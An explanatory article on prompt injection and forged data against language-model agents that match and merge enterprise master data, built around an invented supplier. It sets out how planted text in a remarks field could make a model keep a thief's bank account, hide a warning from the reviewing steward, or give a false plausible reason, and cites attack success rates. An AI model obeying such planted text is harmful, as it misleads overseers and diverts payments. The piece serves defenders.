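# Prompt Injection and Data Leakage in AI Systems That Read and Write Enterprise Master Data

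## Master data and the models that propose changes to it

Master data are shared records, such as those of customers, suppliers and products, that many of a company's systems rely on. NATO's terminology listing defines them as data about the entities that are "independent and fundamental" for an organisation and that it refers to when it carries out transactions. For example, a supplier's record is master data, but an invoice naming that supplier is not. Companies keep these records in dedicated software called master data management systems, and until recently office staff and fixed rules maintained them. Over the past two years, makers of this software have connected it to language models that compare records, suggest merges, fill gaps and, in some configurations, write the changes themselves. Much of the text these models read comes from outside the company, in suppliers' forms, partners'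 files and web pages, so the people who wrote it have some influence over what the models do.

### One supplier, two records

Tarnbeck Fasteners, an invented company used as the example from here on, sells bolts to a manufacturer that has two records of Tarnbeck. A clerk typed the first into the purchasing system when the two firms began to trade. The second came from the supplier portal, a website where suppliers maintain their own details. Each is a source record, which is a record as it arrives from one system, form, file or partner, before anyone combines it with others.

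| Field | Purchasing record | Portal record | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Tarnbeck Fasteners Ltd | Tarnbeck Fasteners Limited | Purchasing clerks; the supplier, in the portal | All staff; the supplier |
| Tax number | 204-118-77 | 204 118 77 | Purchasing clerks; the supplier, in the portal | Purchasing and finance staff; the supplier |
| Bank account | ends in 4471 | ends in 9026 | Finance staff; the supplier, in the portal | Finance staff; the supplier |
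| Delivery remarks | (empty) | "Use gate 3, ring ahead" | Warehouse staff; the supplier, in the portal | Warehouse and purchasing staff; carriers; the supplier |
| Origin label | purchasing | portal | The intake software | Data stewards |
| Internal contract price | €41.20 per thousand | (none) | Purchasing managers | Purchasing managers |

The internal contract price is the most that the manufacturer's buyers will pay when the contract comes up for renewal, so they keep it from every supplier, including Tarnbeck.

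Matching, also called entity resolution, means deciding whether two records describe the same real person, company or thing, such as whether Tarnbeck "Ltd" and Tarnbeck "Limited", with the same tax number, are one firm. If they are, the company combines them into a golden record, the single record it treats as correct, with one bank account. It selects the account using survivorship rules, which determine which source's value to keep. If the newest value takes priority, the company keeps the account ending in 9026. If purchasing outranks the portal, it keeps the one ending in 4471. A data steward, the employee who reviews and approves such changes, might telephone Tarnbeck before letting the account number change.

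Anyone who can log in as Tarnbeck, including a thief with a stolen password, can write four of the six fields. Text that someone outside the company's control could have written or altered is untrusted text, even if all of it is true. The table has no column for the model because, in the simplest set-up, the model reads every row, including the price and the delivery remarks.

### From intake to the copies

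The portal record enters as a file or a message, and the intake software attaches the origin label. A model may then start work at once, without an employee opening the record first. *AI agents*, part of the documentation from the master data vendor CluedIn, describes how the arrival of a new source can trigger an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. In its example, the agent profiles the data from a new supplier source, compares them with the existing supplier records, suggests which columns correspond, checks for duplicates and submits its proposed actions to a data steward.

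The next step, normalising, puts values into a common form. "Limited" becomes "Ltd", the tax number loses its spaces, and "7th April 2021" becomes "20210407". The date example comes from *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of language models in data preparation by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Rules do most of this well. CluedIn's *What Is Agentic Master Data Management and How Does It Actually Work?* leaves valid formats, code lists and required fields to rules, and gives agents the ambiguous classifications, the search for duplicates and the enrichment of incomplete records. Where a model helps with normalising, Zhou and colleagues see a shift towards having it write a cleaning program once and then running that program over the data. The aim is to cut costs, but it also means that most rows never pass through the model.

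Then the software looks for candidate matches. A million supplier records make about 500 billion possible pairs, so no system compares them all. The software picks out pairs that share a key, such as a tax number or the opening letters of a name, and matching rules settle the clear cases. The doubtful ones go into a queue. *Resolve matches with Resolver*, documentation from another vendor, Reltio, shows a sample account in which 27,001 individuals and 54 organisations have unresolved potential matches. Stewards used to work through such queues by hand, and several vendors now offer agents to do this work.

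To show a model the Tarnbeck pair, the software has to assemble a prompt, the text the model receives. CluedIn's *Artificial Intelligence* documents a simple way of doing this in a feature that fills gaps in golden records. An administrator writes a sentence with placeholders, such as one asking for an organisation's country based on its address. The software inserts the record's own address into the instruction where the placeholder was, then writes the model's answer to another field of the golden record.

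An agent's prompt grows with each tool call. Ataccama's *MCP Server in MDM* describes agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs call outside tools. One call lists the open match proposals, another fetches the matching rules, and a third fetches the records. Each result is added to the prompt, and column names and descriptions enter it the same way. Ataccama's *Set Up the MDM MCP Server* advises administrators to write those descriptions carefully, because the agents have no other information about how the database is laid out.

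The model would output a proposal, which is a suggested change that nobody has yet written to the data. For the pair, it would propose merging the two records and keeping the purchasing one as the survivor, and it would give its reasons. Ataccama's agents record the merge in a draft, attach the draft to a task and explain the merge in a comment. They can draft merges, splits and rematches, but not edits to single fields. Reltio's agent shows the two records side by side and points out shared identifiers, similar names or differences only in suffix. If an administrator has turned on web search, it also brings in values from public sources, which adds web pages to the untrusted text.

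Models are also used in survivorship. Profisee's *Agentic AI for Data Management* describes agents that select the attributes of the final golden record and send ambiguous matches to a steward. CluedIn's enrichment feature treats the model as another source. The administrator gives each source a quality rating, which CluedIn uses to choose between conflicting values. With a high rating, a country that the model inferred from an address could replace one that a clerk typed.

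Proposed changes go through checks and approval before they are written. Ordinary software checks, for example, that a value has a valid format and that the user account behind the agent has the necessary permission. The steward then accepts or rejects the change. Models can also be involved at this stage. SAP (2026) listed help with master data governance among the abilities added to its assistant, Joule, in the last quarter of 2025. SAP also sells a function that drafts change requests from plain language and another that summarises all of a request's changes for the reviewer. A steward who relies on both functions reads a model's summary of a change that a model helped to draft.

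Ataccama lets customers decide whether a steward must approve an agent's changes. *Ataccama launches headless MDM for AI agents & apps* (Sugue, 2026) reports that, in the version released in November 2026, customers can keep an agent's work in draft, send it to a supervisor or let the agent publish it. Two optional tools let the agent make the final decision. One rejects a proposed match, which nobody can undo, and the other publishes drafts. According to Ataccama, both are on in its cloud service, while customers who run the software themselves have to enable them. The agent still needs a user account with the right to publish. With that right, it can also publish edits to single fields that people have drafted, so it can publish more kinds of changes than it can draft.

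The other two vendors offer similar choices. Reltio's *Resolver* lists confirmation before every merge among its safeguards and, directly below, optional "full automation". CluedIn's *AI agents FAQs* calls the agents read-only, which is accurate only in the narrow sense that other CluedIn software carries out their suggestions. If an optional auto-approval setting is on, that software acts as if a person had agreed. The same FAQ says a human must give every approval, which can be true only while the setting is off. CluedIn's own guide puts identity merges and changes to financial data in the highest of three risk classes and recommends the strongest oversight for them, yet an Ataccama agent can draft and publish a merge on its own.

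It is hard to tell how many companies use these options. Ataccama still labels its server experimental. Salesforce (2026), which sells Informatica data software, announced a Data Steward Agent in May and scheduled it for the last quarter of the year. In January, Zhou and colleagues found relatively few agent systems for data preparation that had been both fully studied and put into practice. The products have changed since then, and research on their reliability may not have kept up.

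After a change is approved, either by a person or automatically, the system writes it to the golden record and copies it to every system that uses that record. For Tarnbeck, those are the purchasing, payments and warehouse systems.

### Instructions and data in one stream

None of the older steps in this pipeline could follow instructions in a delivery remark. A matching rule compares tax numbers, so whatever Tarnbeck types about gate 3 has no effect on it. A language model could follow those instructions because of how it receives its input.

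The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, x₁, …, xₙ. It uses the entire sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The sequence includes the manufacturer's instruction to compare two suppliers, the matching rules, both Tarnbeck records and the remark about gate 3. Developers can put markers around the records, but the markers are tokens as well. Training makes models tend to follow the operator's instructions over sentences that merely appear in the data, but nothing in the calculation enforces this.

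Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's value separately, so that the database engine never runs the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A model has only the "next token", with no existing separation between commands and values for a fix to enforce, so the problem may never go away entirely. The article proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can get to use privileges they lack on their behalf. The practical advice is to assume that the model will sometimes be confused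 and to limit what it can do when that happens.

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means placing text where a model will read it so that the model does something its operator did not intend. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. In the Tarnbeck record, the obvious place for such text is the delivery remarks, a free-text field where the supplier can write anything. The planted text may be a command or an imitation of trusted data, such as an origin label. A false bank account can do damage without any injection, even when the model correctly reads it as a bank account.

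### Wrong writes and disclosure

Two kinds of harm can result. The first is a wrong write, in which the model proposes a change that the company would not want and the change reaches the golden record. Suppose the account ending in 9026 belongs to a thief who has got into the portal. If the merge keeps that account, the next payment run sends Tarnbeck's money to the thief. The second is disclosure, in which confidential data reach someone who should not have them. The model that reads Tarnbeck's remarks has also read the figure of €41.20, and it may include that figure in a field that Tarnbeck can see in the portal. Disclosure can also happen without an attacker. Ataccama cautions that the records an agent reads may go to an external model provider, depending on how the customer has set up the AI program.

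Errors in master data spread to more systems than errors in a single application. If a warehouse clerk mistypes an account number in the warehouse's own software, payments still go to the right place, because the payment system doesn't use that software's data. A golden record, however, is meant to be copied to other systems. One part of ISO 8000, the international data quality standard, is written for organisations whose many systems share master data. At the Canadian insurer iA Financial Group, a customer whom Sugue quotes, about a dozen source systems feed the golden record, and the software pushes the result in real time to the systems that use it. A wrong value in that record can reach all of them before a steward opens the review task.

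AI agents elsewhere in the company read the same record, so they will all act on any mistake in it. Ataccama's chief product officer presents this sharing to Sugue as the main benefit, since the agents "are all acting on the same record". A wrong merge also distorts later matching, because the combined record holds the names and numbers of two firms and will match new records that belong to either. Reltio and CluedIn both let users reverse what an agent has done, which repairs the golden record but does not recover a payment already sent or undo the disclosure of a price to a supplier.

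## How text in a record becomes a command

Suppose someone logged in as Tarnbeck leaves the delivery remark "Use gate 3, ring ahead" in place and adds an instruction for any program that compares the records to keep the portal's bank account. A warehouse clerk would ignore or report the instruction, but a language model may follow it. This is instruction injection, the kind of prompt injection in which the model treats data as a command.

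### What counts as instruction injection

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, define it by comparing two calls to the same model. They write a call as LLM(I, D), where I stands for the instructions and D for the data. The data have a trusted part, T, which the company's own software generates, and an untrusted part, U, which outsiders can write. For the Tarnbeck pair, I contains the request to compare two suppliers and the matching rules. T contains the field names and origin labels, and U contains whatever came through the portal. The attacker's text, A, goes inside the untrusted part, which becomes U ∥ A. In slightly shortened notation, the injection succeeds if

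LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ A, (T, U))

On the left, the planted sentence is in the delivery remarks. On the right, the remarks are clean and the same sentence is in the manufacturer's instructions. The sign ≈ means that both calls produce almost the same output, so the supplier has in effect written part of the manufacturer's instructions without having access to them.

By this definition, a planted sentence that the model reads and ignores is only an attempted injection. In data injection, the model mistakes A for part of T rather than part of I.

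Some software mixes instructions and data before the model receives anything. For example, the CluedIn feature that fills gaps in golden records inserts the record's address into the administrator's instruction. If the address contains a command, the software itself puts that command into the instruction it sends to the model.

Instruction injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, a user tries to make a model drop the safety rules its developer trained into it, for instance to get help with a weapon. Following the sentence in Tarnbeck's remarks would break no such rule, because choosing between two bank accounts is an ordinary part of merging records. The only problem is who is making the request. Usage varies, though, and Choi and colleagues count jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection.

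Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection targets a database, which parses queries by exact rules. The attacker must get the punctuation exactly right, and the same input always has the same effect. A command to a language model needs no special syntax and can be phrased in many ways, but a phrasing that works today may fail tomorrow.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a model's training data, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. Instruction injection doesn't change the model, so if someone deletes the planted sentence from the remarks, the next comparison comes out normally. The two attacks can overlap if a company further trains its matching model on its own supplier records, because the planted sentence then also becomes training data.

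### Typed by the user or left in a record

An attacker can inject a command directly, by typing it into the system, or indirectly, by putting it in something the model will retrieve while working for someone else. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives a document, a tool result, a ticket and a web page as examples of the indirect route, and a supplier record works the same way.

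Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a direct attack on business records. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, built a travel booking agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. They gave it a file of invented customers and card numbers, and instructions that restricted its behaviour. The agent did not list the actions it could perform when they first asked, but it listed all of them when they worded the request to resemble its own instructions.

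The researchers next asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details stored with each one. They had given the agent an action that fetches a single record, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking, but the agent ran the action once for each number. Finally, they got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to update bookings so that customers could change their travel dates, and that permission also covered the price.

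Tenable attacked a system it had built itself and did not report how many attempts failed, so the test gives no success rate. Only part of the attack depended on deceiving the model. According to Tenable, the request for other people's reservations involved no trick, and access rules tied to each customer would have blocked it whatever the model did. The price change is the closer parallel to master data, where a company that lets an agent correct a supplier's address may also have given it the right to change the supplier's bank account.

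An attacker who uses a supplier record has less information than Tenable's researchers, who could read each reply and rephrase their request. Someone writing in the portal does not see the prompt, may not know which model will read the text, and might not learn that the attack worked until a payment arrives. But this attacker needs no access to the agent, and the data steward using it has no reason to suspect that anyone else is giving it instructions.

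### From the remarks field to a proposal

The planted sentence goes through several steps before a model reads it. The intake software may check the remarks for length and odd characters, but any sentence is a valid remark, so the planted one is accepted with the origin label "portal". Normalising the sentence doesn't change its meaning, and if a cleaning program does the normalising, no model has read the sentence yet.

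The search for candidate matches ignores the remarks, but the supplier can still influence it through the tax number. If the supplier enters another firm's number in the portal, its record could be compared with that firm's. The planted sentence has an effect at this stage only if the matching rules cannot decide whether the two records match. A difference in the name or address may be enough to cause that.

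For a doubtful pair, the software fetches both records and writes their fields into the prompt. The planted sentence is now a few dozen tokens in a sequence that may contain thousands. If the model's training has worked, the sentence barely changes the probabilities that decide which account to keep. A successful injection changes them enough that the model proposes the account ending in 9026 instead of the one ending in 4471.

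The result looks like any other proposal, with two records, a choice of which should survive, and an account number in a valid format. The model generates its reasons from the same sequence, including the planted sentence, so it might give a plausible reason, such as the portal record being newer, instead of the real cause. To find that cause, the steward would have to open the delivery remarks, which have no obvious connection to a bank account.

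### What the command might ask for

An attacker might want to force a merge. An attacker who registers as a new supplier has a record with no history. If the company merges that record with Tarnbeck's, the attacker's bank account may end up on the record of an established supplier whose invoices the company has yet to pay.

Preventing a merge helps a supplier that the company has blocked for fraud. The supplier can register again under a new name and keep trading as long as nobody matches the new record with the old one. If an agent has Ataccama's irreversible tool for rejecting matches, a single successful injection could keep the two records apart permanently.

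A command can overwrite a field only in ways the agent's tools allow. Ataccama's agents cannot draft edits to single fields, so an attacker who wanted to change an account number would have to do it through a merge that keeps the portal's value. CluedIn's enrichment feature writes the model's answer to a field, so a command could directly overwrite any field that an administrator has set up for enrichment.

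The command might also be to leave something out. An accurate comment on the Tarnbeck merge would include a warning that the two bank accounts differ. Without it, the steward sees two suppliers with nearly the same name and the same tax number, and will probably approve the merge. Suppressing a warning changes no data by itself, but it could be the most useful of these commands to a thief, because the steward is often the last person who could stop a payment to the wrong account.

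### Delay and spread

Months can pass between when someone plants a command in a record and when a model follows it. The command stays in the database until a model reads it, for example because a supplier with a similar name registers or a steward sends an agent a backlog of old matches. By then, the company may have deleted the logs that would show who wrote it. Someone may even have written the command in a remarks field before the company used AI, in which case it would have no effect until the company connected a model to its records. Changing models can also activate an old command, if the new model follows text that the previous one ignored.

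The size and type of a field limit what an attacker can write. A tax number field that accepts only digits cannot hold a command. The request that made Tenable's agent list its actions was a little over 200 characters long, which would fit in many remarks fields but few name fields. A longer field has space for several versions of a command, in case the first fails. Format rules are little help with free text, because a command and a delivery note are both ordinary sentences. Even a name field can hold a few words, and company names vary so much that a rule strict enough to exclude commands would also reject the names of honest suppliers.

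Merging can spread the text even if the model ignores it. Suppose the manufacturer ranks purchasing above the portal for every field. This protects Tarnbeck's bank account details, since the purchasing record already has them. But the purchasing record has no delivery remarks, so the survivorship rules take the portal's, and the planted sentence enters the golden record as part of a correct merge. Unless the system stores an origin for every value, nothing in the golden record shows that the sentence came from an outsider.

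Copies of the golden record then carry the sentence into other systems. If the warehouse has an AI assistant that plans deliveries, it will read the remarks. An assistant in the payments department that answers questions about suppliers might read them too. Each has its own tools, and either could run on a weaker model than the one that handled the merge. Even if Tarnbeck's real staff notice the sentence and delete it from the portal, the copies remain until an update replaces them.

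### One record and the answers about others

Having the model reread the matching rules for every pair costs money, so a company can save some of it through batch prompting, which sends the rules once, followed by many pairs. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) writes such a prompt as Prefix ∥ q₁ ∥ … ∥ qₙ, where the prefix is the shared text, here the rules, and each q is a query, here one pair. The model returns the answers r₁ ∥ … ∥ rₙ. Each answer should depend only on the prefix and its own query, but the model calculates all the answers from one sequence, so a command in one query can change the answers to the others. For example, a sentence in Tarnbeck's remarks could affect a proposal about a paint supplier.

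Yue and Yao tested this with 400 questions, half mathematics and half reading comprehension, in 80 batches of five. They prepared 150 commands. Some told the model to attach unwanted text, such as a link, to every answer, and others interfered with the answers, for example by subtracting 1. The researchers added one command at a time to a random question in each batch, which produced 8,000 attacked batches. On average, the attacks succeeded on 92.5% of queries with GPT-4o and 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the command interfered with the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 92.0% to 24.6%. No model refused an attacked batch or flagged it as unsafe.

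Doubling the batch size to ten questions made little difference, with averages of 91.9% and 69.3% over another 4,000 batches. The position of the command mattered more. Commands in the first question worked best, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the success rate differed by up to 27% between the beginning and the middle of the batch. If the software sorts suppliers alphabetically, an attacker can influence that position by choosing a name. Yue and Yao also added an instruction to handle each query independently. This cut the average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to below 2% but did much less for small models, and an attacker can include a command to ignore that instruction.

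Newer models have replaced all of these, and today's would very likely resist better. More recently, *Safety in Batches* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a different failure, whether models would answer a harmful question placed among harmless ones. GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash refused all 100 questions in a standard harmful set when each was asked alone. In batches, the attack succeeded on 52%, 66% and 53% of them, respectively. This is jailbreaking, so the figures don't measure how often a command would pass from one supplier's record to another's. They do show that in 2026 the other queries in a batch still changed how models handled a question.

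A company that stops batching will still have some of this problem, because matching needs at least two records in the prompt. An agent's prompt also keeps earlier tool results, so the remarks for the first pair of suppliers may still be there when the agent decides on the twentieth pair.

### How often current models follow planted commands

Developers now train models to ignore commands in data, and this training works well against familiar attacks. Choi and colleagues ran 935 existing instruction injections against an agent that used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. Two of the attacks (0.2%) succeeded, although the agent had no defence beyond the model's own training.

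*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, found much higher rates, even for some newer models. It adds attacks to professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers discovered in practice. Across the first 21 models that the company tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases, with rates ranging from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

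Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. NeuralTrust, another security company, quotes OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's October results for a newer model. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT firm ctsd, compares that model with Claude Opus 5. The table gives each result as the share of attacks that succeeded.

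| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 935 existing attacks | 0.2% | Choi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Known attacks through connected services | 0.0% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks through search and function calls | about 9% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Office tasks | 33.3% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
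| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks | 8.5% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect attacks | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | Office tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | 2.4% | PromptArmor |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears three times, with results from zero to a third. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 does better than GPT-6 Astra in ctsd's comparison and worse in PromptArmor's, though the difference in PromptArmor's may be chance, since its margins of error are about four percentage points either way.

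The choice of attacks probably explains much of the variation. OpenAI describes the injection test in its GPT-5.2 system card as one of "known" attacks. Developers can train a model against known attacks, and AgentDojo has been public since 2024. PromptArmor, a security company, looked for attacks that still work on the newest models, and it uses its high success rates as publicity. A supplier who copied an old command from the internet would probably fail about as often as the attacks on GPT-5.2 did, but one who wrote a new command might succeed more often.

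Results also depend on where the model encounters the text. Cross reports GPT-6 Sol's resistance as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

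The later Claude Opus 4.8 had a worse coding result. According to VentureBeat, single attack attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model was not necessarily weaker, because the attacks came from a tool that adjusts them to the target, and such tools also improve.

None of these tests centres on supplier records, so a company has to judge which one resembles its own system. If a model compares two records and can return only a few fixed answers, the restricted coding environment is probably the better guide. An agent that searches the web, writes comments and publishes drafts does work closer to PromptArmor's office tasks.

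Newer models seem to resist prompt injections better. PromptArmor's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" to them than Sol. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a company less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

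1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 10% rate that PromptArmor measured for Claude Fable 5.2, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds. A company with a million supplier records could receive 500 attempts without noticing. An attacker might register several suppliers or put many versions of a command in one long field. A single planted command can also get another chance each time the software compares its record with a new one.

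The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. A model tends to give the same response to the same text, especially if the developer sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. Then 500 copies of a sentence amount to little more than one attempt. The average may also combine very different commands. The two attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.2 might work nearly every time, and the other 933 never. An attacker's success would then depend much more on which command they chose than on how many times they repeated it.

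Commands with different wording may exploit the same weakness. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) collects many successful attacks, they may all be versions of the same one.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder reported that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, a 17.8% chance per attempt would make success within 200 independent attempts almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Every attempt apparently failed in some of the test scenarios.

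Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who can learn from each failure and make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Tenable's researchers could do this within seconds because the agent answered them. A supplier gets slower feedback, but if the portal shows which bank account the manufacturer has on file, a thief can check whether 9026 has replaced 4471 and, if it hasn't, rewrite the remark.

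## How false or forged data steers a proposal without any command

A thief who has logged in as Tarnbeck can steer a proposal without planting a command, by typing the account ending in 9026 into the bank account field. This is a false value, meaning that the model reads the field correctly but the entry is untrue. The thief could also write delivery remarks that imitate part of the database, such as another Tarnbeck record that appears to come from purchasing. This is data injection, in which the model treats untrusted text as trusted data. Neither the number nor the imitation contains an instruction, so training a model to ignore planted commands does little against either.

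### Supplier payment fraud

Criminals were sending companies false bank details long before language models were connected to supplier databases. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, counts these cases as invoice and mandate scams. A criminal poses as a supplier, builder or solicitor and claims that the bank details have changed. The victim then sends a genuine payment to the criminal's account. Banks reported 2,305 cases in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million, the lowest since the figures began in 2020, when losses were £68.8 million. Victims got back 48% of what they lost in 2025. Business accounts lost £28.0 million of the 2025 total in 1,217 cases, or about £23,000 per case.

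In the United States, the FBI put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, with most of the money sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. That category is wider than supplier fraud because it also covers criminals who pose as a company's own executives.

A fraud in Baltimore followed much the same course as the Tarnbeck example. According to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*, a fraudster submitted a fake supplier contact form in Workday, the city's business software, in December 2024. The fraudster then tricked accounts payable staff into changing a vendor's bank account. The scheme diverted $1.52 million, of which the city recovered $721,236.

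A model that sees only the two Tarnbeck records cannot tell a supplier's new account from a thief's, because nothing in a record distinguishes them. Baltimore's staff could at least have telephoned the vendor. A model might still help by flagging every change of account, including ones that a tired clerk would miss. But if the company lets an agent publish its own merges, it removes the clerk who might have called the vendor.

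The success rates for planted commands don't apply to false values. If the rule is to keep the newest value, ordinary software will keep the account ending in 9026 every time, whether or not a model is involved.

### Would a careful clerk be fooled too?

One way to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart is to ask whether the entry would fool a careful clerk viewing the same record on the database screen, where every field has its own labelled box. If it would, it is a false value, and if it would fool only the model, it is probably data injection. The thief's account number looks real on the screen. An imitation record inside the delivery remarks doesn't, because the clerk sees a single box containing a lot of strange punctuation.

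The clerk has to see every character that the model receives. Choi and colleagues mention an attack on résumé screening in which applicants add invented work experience that is invisible on the page. Zhang and colleagues, who described the attack, call it data injection, but under the definitions used here it is a false value, because the model correctly reads the text as part of the applicant's résumé. A clerk who could see the hidden lines might also believe them.

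A misleading company name is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker registers a firm called Tarnbeck Fasteners Holdings and signs it up as a supplier, hoping that the manufacturer will merge its record with Tarnbeck's. The name could fool a clerk, so this isn't data injection. It may not be a false value either, since the firm may have that name. The name is misleading because it suggests a connection to Tarnbeck, even though the model reads the name itself correctly.

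A line in the remarks stating that finance has verified the bank account could be a false value or data injection. At the manufacturer, warehouse staff also write in the remarks field. If employees sometimes leave notes there about other departments' checks, a careful clerk might believe the line, which makes it a false value. If finance records its checks in a separate field, the clerk would wonder why a supplier's remark mentions one. If a model mistook the line for an entry in that separate field, that would be data injection. The attacker can make this mistake more likely by copying the field's name and punctuation.

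The test fails for names altered to escape a sanctions check. A careful clerk may recognise "Abdurrahman" as a Turkish spelling of "Abd al-Rahman" when software does not. Only the software is fooled, yet nobody has forged any part of the record. The test therefore needs a second question about what the software got wrong. In data injection, the model misidentifies where a piece of text came from, or which record or field it belongs to. Here the software correctly treats the text as the customer's name but fails to match it with another spelling.

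### Names that force or escape a match

Rule-based matching is easy to push towards a false match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs of records, mostly from sanctions lists and registers of politicians. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name but different identity numbers and different fathers. A rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. In the researchers' test, the matcher wrongly joined 14.1% of all pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o.

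The model's decision depends heavily on how the prompt tells it to treat missing data. The default prompt in this study stated that "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference" and told the model to declare a match unless it found a conflict. That makes sense for sanctions lists, where many fields are empty. In a supplier database, it could help the owner of Tarnbeck Fasteners Holdings, who can leave the tax number blank so that the model finds no conflict with Tarnbeck's.

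Others want to avoid a match, such as blocked suppliers that register again and people under sanctions who open bank accounts. Sanctions screening, which compares customers and suppliers with official lists of people and firms that companies may not deal with, has more evidence available than ordinary supplier matching. *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), from the British sanctions office OFSI, discusses the office's £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland, whose automated screening had missed a spelling variation of a listed man's name. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026), the variation was in the UK passport he used to open the account. He may not have disguised anything, but a system that misses the spelling in a passport would probably also miss a deliberate change.

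The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found the same weakness when it tested sanctions screening systems. A-Team Insight reports that the systems identified the sanctioned party in 90% of alerts when the name matched exactly and 75% when it varied slightly. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) adds that some firms had tested their systems so little that they could not easily detect disguised names.

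Language models may make evasion harder or easier, depending on which screening method they replace. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared them with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. On average, the models raised detection rates by 11% and cut false alarms by 92% relative to the best fuzzy method. But the rule-based matcher in the study by Smith and colleagues found 99.4% of true matches, compared with 99.1% for GPT-4o and 92% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its operators had set it to catch almost everything and left the false alarms to their staff. That matcher would be harder to evade than Claude Opus 4.5, even though the model made fewer mistakes overall, but the researchers did not test deliberate evasion.

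The search for candidate pairs may miss more people than the model does. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 synthetic bank customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy search found all the listed people whose names were unchanged but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Adding a search that compares model-computed numerical representations of names raised this to 74%, and the remaining 26% would never have reached an analyst or language model.

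Three language models then reviewed the alerts from the fuzzy search and wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people it had found. Each model had its own weakness. For one, 20 of 21 misses involved a small discrepancy in the date of birth, although the bank's policy required it to disregard such discrepancies. Another often correctly described the name and date as compatible but cleared the person anyway. Huyut generated these discrepancies by rule, but someone who knew of such a weakness could introduce one deliberately. A company that screens suppliers in the same way could also miss a listed supplier in either the fuzzy search or the model's review.

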